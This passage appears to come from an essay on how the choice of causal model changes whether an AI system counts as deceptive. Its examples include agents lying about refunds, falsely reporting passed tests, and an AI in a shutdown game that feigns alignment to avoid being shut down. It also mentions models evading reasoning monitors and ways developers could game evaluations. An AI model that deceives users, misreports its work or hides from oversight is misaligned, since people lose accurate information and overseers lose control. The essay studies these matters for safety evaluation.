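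McDonald also points out that the meaning of a negation depends on the background. In a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, "not red" means cyan, but elsewhere it could mean any other colour. In the refund case, "if the agent hadn't lied" could likewise mean "if it had refused to answer" or "if it had apologised", and people who disagree about whether the agent intended the false belief may have different alternatives in mind.

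Her version of relativism doesn't cover every case, though. It works well for the misleading chart, where the evaluators hold different facts fixed. We can extend it to the refund, because a reference set is a list of things the agent could have done. It may also cover the inflated figure, since McDonald explains the effect of norms on causal judgement as a preference for some background possibilities over others. But it doesn't cover the jacket buyer, where both models are accurate relative to the same possibilities and differ only in how finely they describe them. Nor does it cover the false test report, where the evaluators differ over whose model to use. In these two cases, the verdict has to be relative to the model itself. Some theories of causation already work this way. *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory* (Ackermans, 2025) describes a recent theory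 by Andreas and Günther as one of "model-relative actual causation".

The main objection to the *relative* rule is that it doesn't answer the question. Someone who asks whether the support agent deceived a customer learns that it did compared with refusing and didn't compared with apologising. The rule also allows selective reporting, since a developer could state only the comparison that favours its system. McDonald would reply that the answer is determinate once we specify the background. She adds that restricting models to serious possibilities loses determinacy too. Her reply is convincing about causation but doesn't remove the risk of selective reporting, though stating the comparison at least lets readers ask about the missing one.

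### Conditions that hold in different models

So far we have treated "deceived" as a single verdict in each model. But the definition has three conditions: the speaker intends the target's decision, the target has a false belief, and the speaker doesn't share it. We could apply a rule to the whole definition or to each condition separately. For the *some* rule, these are different:

$$\exists M\,\big[C_1(M) \wedge C_2(M) \wedge C_3(M)\big] \quad\text{or}\quad \exists M\,C_1(M) \;\wedge\; \exists M\,C_2(M) \;\wedge\; \exists M\,C_3(M).$$

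The left side requires one apt model to satisfy all three conditions, while the right side allows each condition to hold in a different model. The two sides differ in the *scope* of "some model", meaning how much of the sentence the phrase applies to.

Suppose the shopping assistant calls a jacket waterproof whenever the shop's records show that it keeps out rain. The records are wrong about one jacket, and a buyer who wanted to stay dry buys it. The jacket would also fail a much stricter laboratory pressure test, which the assistant never checks for and the buyer doesn't care about. Two evaluators each include a variable for whether the jacket is waterproof, but one means that it keeps out rain and the other means that it passes the pressure test.

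| Condition | "Waterproof" means keeps out rain | "Waterproof" means passes the pressure test |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant intends the purchase | yes | yes |
| Buyer falsely believes the jacket is waterproof | yes | no |
| Assistant does not believe the jacket is waterproof | no | yes |
| Deception | no | no |

If we apply the *some* rule to each condition separately, all three hold, and we would conclude that the assistant deceived the buyer. But the assistant made an honest mistake about the rain, and it misled nobody about the pressure test. The definition requires all three conditions to be about the same proposition, and taking them from different models lets the proposition change from one condition to another.

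This problem arises only when we can't combine the evaluators' choices. Suppose one evaluator chose a reference set that satisfies the condition on intention, and another chose a description of the decision that satisfies the conditions on belief. We could often put both choices in one model, which we can't do with two meanings of "waterproof". If that model were apt and still satisfied every condition, the two versions of the rule would agree.

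The *all* rule has no such problem with these conditions, because "every model satisfies all three" means the same as "each condition holds in every model". But it has a similar problem with "or". Suppose every apt model implies that an agent deceived a user about either the cost of a job or its duration, but the models disagree about which. Under the *all* rule, the agent deceived the user about one or the other, yet it didn't deceive them about the cost and didn't deceive them about the duration.

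### Majority voting and the discursive dilemma

Counting models doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose there are three apt models, and each satisfies a different pair of conditions.

| Model | Intends the decision | Target's false belief | Speaker doesn't share it | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

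Each condition for deception holds in two of the three models, so a majority vote on the conditions implies that the system deceived. But a vote on deception itself gives a unanimous "no", because at least one condition fails in every model.

The same thing can happen in a court with several judges. One majority may find that a contract was valid and a different majority that the defendant broke it, while most judges reject at least one of these claims and so find the defendant not liable. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in law, and the philosopher Philip Pettit called its general form the *discursive dilemma*. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. For logically connected claims like these, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual judgements, treat all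 individuals alike, treat all claims alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

A procedure for combining models therefore has to drop some requirement, and the obvious candidate is the requirement to treat all the claims alike. We could combine the models' verdicts on deception and ignore their results on each condition, or combine the results on each condition and let those determine the verdict. Both approaches have merit for courts, because judges disagree about the same questions and each question may matter in later cases. But a condition may not mean the same thing in every model of deception, as the two meanings of "waterproof" show, so it is safer to test the whole definition within each model and only then combine the results.

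If we test the whole definition in each model, we have to use the same description of the decision to judge both the assistant's intention and the buyer's belief. This is a drawback in the original jacket case, where proportionality favoured a two-option decision for judging the intention and a three-option decision for judging the belief.

### Where the weights could come from

The *weighted* rule includes the *some* and *all* rules as extremes, provided every apt model has a weight above 0. It is the *some* rule if any degree above 0 counts as deception, and the *all* rule if only a degree of 1 counts. For thresholds in between, we need to know the weights.

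Assigning probabilities to models makes sense when a modeller is unsure which equations are true, because more observations would change those probabilities. But Halpern and Hitchcock call the choice of variables partly subjective, and in a residual disagreement more observations would favour neither model, so there is no frequency to measure. The models also can't be weighted by how well they predict what happened, because both are already accurate.

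If we weight the models equally, the degree of deception depends on how we count them. The two-option model of the jacket buyer gives "no" and the three-option model gives "yes", so the degree is 0.5. If the basic jacket comes in black and green, a model that separates the colours gives another "yes", and the degree rises to 0.67. If we instead split "don't buy" into closing the page at once and browsing first, we get another "no", and the degree falls to 0.33. By adding enough irrelevant distinctions of either kind, an evaluator could bring the degree as close as they liked to any number between 0 and 1. We could prevent this by grouping models that differ only in irrelevant ways and weighting the groups, but then we would have to say which distinctions are relevant, which is what the evaluators disagreed about.

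We could also weight the models by asking people which one they prefer. If 70% chose the three-option model, its weight of 0.7 would be evidence about how people describe purchases, but it wouldn't mean that the assistant was 70% deceptive.

The weights could instead depend on the evaluator's purpose, so that someone studying bad purchases gives the three-option model all the weight and someone studying total sales gives it none. There is a reason for these weights, but the *relative* rule conveys the same information more clearly.

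### What a degree of deception would mean

Even if we had settled on weights, it would still be unclear what a degree of 0.5 means. It isn't the probability that further investigation would show the assistant deceived the buyer, because there is nothing left to find. It doesn't measure harm either, since the jacket and the refund both get 0.5 in the table no matter how much the leaking jacket harms the buyer.

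Other quantities do come in degrees we can interpret. A message might raise the proportion of users with a false belief from 40% to 60%, or a buyer who acts on a false belief might end up 7 units worse off than one who knows the truth. These differences arise within a single model, so they would exist even if everyone agreed on the model. One could reasonably call a message more deceptive if it misleads more people or misleads them more seriously, but the share of apt models with a "yes" doesn't measure how many people are misled or how seriously.

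Calculating the degree separately for each condition brings back the problem of scope. With equal weights on models A, B and C, each condition has a weight of 2/3. Multiplying these weights, as though the conditions were independent, gives a degree of deception of 8/27, or about 0.3. But the speaker deceived the target in none of the models, so the correct degree is 0. If we knew only the three separate weights, the correct degree could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

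## Whether safety evaluations can tolerate the disagreement

An evaluator usually wants a verdict on deception in order to do something, such as retrain a system, warn its users or delay its release. If every apt model supports the same action, the evaluator can take that action without choosing a model.

### When every model recommends the same action

In the refund case, the lie and the apology each earned the support agent 1 point. Suppose the developer adds a bonus of 0.01 for stating correctly what the shop's records show. The apology now earns 1.01 and the lie still earns 1, so an agent that maximises its score will apologise. The evaluators agree on these payoffs, so they can adopt the bonus without settling whether the agent intended the false belief.

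Other decisions require weighing one kind of mistake against another. Suppose it costs 10 to leave a deceptive system alone and 1 to intervene against a system that did not deceive. Let $w$ be the combined weight of the apt models with the verdict "deceived". Intervening has an expected cost of $1 - w$, and leaving the system alone has an expected cost of $10w$. Intervening is therefore better if

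$$1 - w < 10w, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 0.09.$$

With two equally weighted models that disagree, $w$ is 0.5, so the expected loss is 0.5 from intervening and 5 from leaving the system alone. The evaluators don't have to agree on equal weights, since any $w$ from 0.1 to 1 leads to the same decision. With up to ten equally weighted models, a "yes" in one of them is enough to justify intervening.

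The weights can matter when the losses are different. If the only way to intervene is to withdraw a service that many people rely on, the loss from a false alarm might be 30. Intervening is then better only if $w$ exceeds 30/40, or 0.75, so a weight of 0.5 is no longer enough. If both mistakes carry the same loss, the threshold is 0.5, and a small change in the weights can reverse the decision.

The calculation also treats $w$ like a probability, which it isn't. The evaluator can often avoid this by calculating the harm directly. A buyer whose jacket leaks is 7 worse off than if they had known the truth. One premium jacket in five leaks, so accurate labels would save buyers an average of 1.4 each. If labelling costs 1 per jacket, it is worth doing whether or not we call the assistant's claim deception.

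### Uses that depend on the verdict

Some decisions, such as **comparing systems**, depend on the verdict itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two support agents each handle 1,000 chats. Agent A lies in 60 chats, and an apology would also have closed each of them. Agent B lies in 30, all with customers who would have rejected an apology and kept the chat open.

| | Lies | Deceptions if the alternative is refusing | Deceptions if the alternative is apologising |
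|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Agent B | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A deceives twice as often as B if we compare each lie with refusing to answer, but never deceives anyone if we compare each lie with apologising. We could not settle which comparison to use by testing the agents on more chats.

The same choice can determine whether a company releases a system. If a company won't release an agent that deceives customers in more than 5% of chats, A fails at 6% under one comparison and passes at 0% under the other.

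The disagreement also affects training labels. Suppose training subtracts 0.5 from the score of any reply labelled deceptive. If the labeller compares A's lies with refusing, the lies are labelled deceptive and score 0.5, so A learns to apologise instead, which scores 1. If the labeller compares them with apologising, they aren't labelled deceptive and still score 1, so training gives A no reason to stop lying. Random labelling errors may partly cancel out in a large dataset, but this disagreement affects every chat of a particular kind in the same way.

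Assigning blame raises a similar problem. Under the item model, but not the format model, the agent's choice of the misleading chart caused the manager's false belief. Someone using the format model might instead blame whoever gave the agent only misleading figures to choose from.

Halpern and Hitchcock describe a traffic accident that a traffic engineer attributes to bad road design, an educator to poor driver training, a sociologist to a nearby pub and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup. They consider all four answers reasonable. But a court that has to decide who pays can't just accept all four, and Halpern and Hitchcock say a lawyer must be able to justify the model behind a causal claim.

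### Choosing variables to suit the purpose

One can justify a set of variables by showing that the evaluation's purpose requires it, and this need not be a matter of taste. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of cholesterol with different effects on heart disease. The effect of raising total cholesterol is ambiguous because it depends on which kind rises, even in a study with no confounding or random error.

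The same test applies to the jacket buyer. "Make the buyer buy a jacket" is ambiguous if we want to know how the buyer fares, because the leaking premium jacket is worth −6 to them and the basic jacket is worth 1. It is unambiguous if we want to know how much the assistant earns, because it earns 1 from either jacket. Someone protecting buyers should therefore use three options, under which the assistant's claim is deceptive. Two options are enough for someone auditing the assistant's sales, but under them the claim is not deceptive.

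This settles the jacket case once we specify the purpose, but the test can require too much detail. If the shop sells insurance against leaks, "buy the premium jacket" is also ambiguous, since a leaking jacket is worth −6 without insurance and −0.5 with it. If we treat buying with insurance and buying without it as separate options, we return to the earlier difficulty that a buyer who takes out insurance no longer counts as believing that the jacket is waterproof.

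A preference for simpler variables can also produce explanations that are too abstract. Woodward's theory explains an outcome by what would change it under intervention. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that this theory doesn't constrain the choice of variables effectively, so it either fails to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or recommends explanations that are too abstract. An evaluator interested only in the assistant's earnings might similarly choose the variable "the assistant gets paid", which leaves out the buyer.

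Choosing a causal model by purpose also makes results harder to combine, since two evaluations of the same assistant may count different things as deception. And it is open to abuse, because a shop that doesn't like the result of a consumer protection study could redescribe the study as a sales audit and report no deception.

### Does this make deception a matter of convention?

If the evaluator's purpose can change the verdict, whether a system deceived may seem to depend as much on the evaluator as on the system. Halpern and Hitchcock accept some subjectivity, but they think a modeller can defend a choice of variables by showing that other choices give inaccurate, misleading or incomplete predictions.

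They illustrate this with a careless camper who plans a trip in early June. He will go unless the forest burns in May, and if he goes, he will leave a campfire unattended and burn the forest down in June. If a single variable represents whether the forest burns at all, then the camper goes if and only if there is no fire, and there is a fire if and only if he goes, which is contradictory. If the variable instead has the values "no fire", "fire in May" and "fire in June", the model implies that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the beginning of the month. Using separate variables for May and June avoids both problems.

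We can reject the bad models of the camper without considering anyone's interests. But we can't use this method to choose between two models that both predict correctly, as in a residual disagreement.

McDonald discusses Woodward's suggestion that we may have to settle for heuristics or *defeasible* principles, meaning ones that good reasons can override in a particular case. Whether a model is apt would then depend more on judgement than on strict rules. She thinks this suits causal explanation, which is already partly practical, better than it suits causation. If aptness depends on judgement, what causes what may depend on our minds, or we may be unable to identify it reliably. She thinks it is too early to accept either conclusion.

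Others are less worried about this kind of dependence. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) points out that the practical goal of Woodward's theory is to define causal concepts that help us work out how we could deliberately change things. Woodward originally defined causation relative to a set of variables, but he later removed this relativity from his most general notion of a cause. The paper says few people have examined the change, presumably because it seems a harmless way to keep causal relations objective.

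Safety evaluation also has a practical goal, and I don't think relying partly on convention makes it arbitrary. Speed limits are set by convention, but there is still a fact about whether a driver broke one. The convention becomes a problem if drivers can choose their own limits after the journey.

### Fixing the model before testing

Evaluators could prevent this by writing down their variables, alternatives and norms before they see any results. The law often fixes norms in advance, as Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate with legal standards for seat belt strength. If a belt falls short of the standard and breaks in a fatal crash, a court can count the belt as a cause of the death. If it meets the standard but breaks under extreme forces, people will blame the circumstances of the crash instead.

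A published rule that reports must give the true number could settle the case of the inflated monthly figure in the same way. The verdict would be that the inflation caused the false belief.

Fixing the model also settles the refund case, but even a rule that sounds fair can settle it badly. If the rule is to compare each reply with the honest reply that would have earned most, it excuses all 60 of A's lies, because the apology is the highest-earning honest reply in each case.

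A fixed model can also prevent evaluators from using what they learn during testing. In the used-car sale, the assistant's intention to cause a false belief appears only after we add a variable for the customer's trust. An evaluator who had ruled out new variables would have to answer "no". The plan could allow new variables but no new alternatives or norms. As long as the background stays fixed, conservative additions never change a "yes" on intention to "no", so nobody could use them to hide an intention the evaluator had already found. They could still produce a false "yes", as in Bob's garage fire.

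A developer who has already tested a system privately may know which causal model gives it a better result. A's developer could register "apologising" as the comparison in advance, which would remove all 60 lies from the count. It would be safer for someone who has not seen the private results to choose one comparison for all systems.

### Reporting several comparisons

Evaluators could report the same list of comparisons for every system instead of choosing one. For the support agents, this would mean publishing the whole table. Doing so would settle the refund case by replacing the single verdict with two. It would also give developers information about both agents that they couldn't get from either comparison alone. Agent A lies even when honesty would serve it equally well, so a tiny bonus for honesty should be enough to stop it. Agent B earns 1 from a lie and nothing from an apology,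 so the bonus would have to exceed 1.

The drawback is that the list can grow quickly. Two reasonable choices each for the variables, the alternatives, the norms and the point of view give 16 combinations. Some may be impossible or redundant, but a company whose release rule allows deception in at most 5% of chats still needs to know which result to use.

A developer could also abuse a long list by adding many comparisons that nearly always give "no", then announcing that its system passed most of them. Readers should therefore see who chose the list and why each comparison is on it.

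### Taking the cautious verdict

An evaluator who needs one answer could adopt the *some* rule, which settles all five worked cases of residual disagreement as "yes".

Suppose that of 1,000 episodes, 20 are deceptive under every apt model and another 100 under only some. With the earlier losses of 1 for each false alarm and 10 for each missed deception, the cautious choice is to flag all 120. The loss from false alarms would then be at most 100, whereas the loss from missed deception could reach 1,000 if only the 20 were flagged.

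If the harm from a false alarm were greater than 10, the cautious choice would be to flag only the 20. This could easily happen when the verdict assigns blame, since a false accusation may do more damage than failing to make a true one. An evaluator therefore has to state how harmful each kind of error is before calling either verdict cautious.

The rule also reproduces any false positive from an apt model, like the one about Bob's fire. Suppose a user misreads an honest report and forms a false belief. If adding a variable to the model made this side effect count as intended, the rule could classify the honest report as deception.

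This makes comparisons unreliable, because the more people search for such variables, the more they are likely to find. A system that attracts close attention would look more deceptive than an equally honest system that nobody examines. A competitor could exploit this by searching for odd causal models of a rival system's behaviour and publishing only those under which it counts as deceptive.

### A definition without intention or belief

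Much of the disagreement concerns intention, so another option is to drop intention from the definition. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) define an *incentive to deceive* without referring to intentions or beliefs. They call this a *functional* definition.

Their main example is a game in which an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with humans or not, and knows which. It chooses whether to help humans. A human sees the choice but not whether the system is aligned, then decides whether to shut it down. Let $V$ be 1 if the system is aligned and −1 if not. Let $D_S$ be 1 if it helps and −1 if not, and let $D_T$ be 1 if the human leaves it running and −1 if the human shuts it down. The payoffs are

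$$U_S = V D_S + 10 D_T, \qquad U_T = V D_T.$$

In the equilibrium they consider, the system always helps, and the human shuts down only systems that don't.

| System's policy | Earns when aligned | Earns when unaligned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Help only when aligned | 11 | −9 | 1 |

The system has an incentive to deceive the human about $V$ if three conditions hold:

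- **Influence.** Some policy that is worse for the system would change what the human does, assuming that the human responds to it as well as possible. If the system helped only when aligned, the human would shut it down half the time instead of never.
- **Signalling.** This influence disappears if the human can observe $V$. The human would then shut down every unaligned system and no aligned one, whatever the system did.
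- **Deception.** The human acts differently from how they would act if they observed $V$. In fact they never shut the system down, but if they observed $V$ they would do so half the time.

All three conditions hold, so the system has an incentive to deceive the human.

This definition applies to the false test report. Suppose programs usually pass their tests, so the user can sensibly approve them on the coding agent's word, and suppose the agent always reports a pass. Accurate reports would earn it less reward and would lead the user to reject the programs that fail. A user who could see the results would reject those programs whatever the agent said. All three conditions hold, so the agent has an incentive to deceive the user. We don't need a variable for the user's belief, and it doesn't matter whether the agent has one.

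This definition, however, no longer excludes honest mistakes. Suppose the tennis umpire who is right 99% of the time earns a reward for correct calls. Calling every ball "in" would be worse for the umpire and would change how the players act. The players would ignore the calls if they could see where each ball landed, so the umpire's mistakes sometimes make them act differently than they would if they could see. Under this definition, the umpire therefore has an incentive to deceive the players.

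Ward and colleagues intend the definition to be broad. It covers lies of omission, and even cases where a system denies someone access to information that the system itself doesn't have. They suggest that such a high standard of truthfulness may be desirable in safety-critical applications.

The definition can also be too narrow. Suppose most customers who ask the support agent about a refund have received one, so they have reason to trust its answer. The agent influences the customer, because refusing to answer would earn it less and leave the chat open. But a customer who could see that there was no refund would still close the chat after an apology and keep it open after a refusal. Because the agent's influence remains, the signalling condition fails. Under the definition, the agent therefore has no incentive to deceive the customer about the refund, even though it lied about it.

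The jacket case has the same result in both models. The assistant's recommendation opens the shop's page, so it would influence even a buyer who knew that the jacket leaked. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to separate what an action signals from its other influence on the target without modelling beliefs. A developer could exploit this by having a system attach something useful, such as a link the user needs, to every false statement.

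The definition also assumes that the target responds as well as possible to the speaker's policy. A reader who trusts monthly figures that a system inflates 95% of the time isn't responding that well, so the definition doesn't directly apply there. Finally, it applies to policies rather than individual episodes. An evaluator can use it to identify an incentive to deceive in the shutdown game, but to count deceptions, they still have to determine in which rounds the system deceived the human.

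### Safety reports in 2026

Recent safety reports by AI developers compare new models with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties". Anthropic describes the behaviour of its Mythos 5 model as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

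These statements cover much more than deception. To draw a conclusion about deception from such a comparison, a reader would need to know whether the evaluators judged both models against the same alternatives and norms. Even if they did, the ranking could depend on which alternatives they used, as it does for agents A and B.

OpenAI's overview also shows how stating a test's conditions can help. It reports that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, but explains that the evidence comes largely from tests in which evaluators instruct the model to do so. Because of that instruction, the tests are better evidence of what the model can do than of what it would try to do unprompted. A reader who didn't know about the instruction could easily mistake a finding about ability for one about intention.

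*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. It says that monitoring written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down, and that the card underestimates how often the model recognises a test. It also notes that the evaluators are largely models from the same family as the one they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique adds that none of this shows that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

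Shared assumptions could include which alternative the graders compare a reply with. Ten automated graders that all compared lies with apologising would agree that agent A never deceived anyone. Developers could check for this by having half the graders compare each reply with a refusal to answer and the other half with an honest answer, then publishing how often the verdicts differ.
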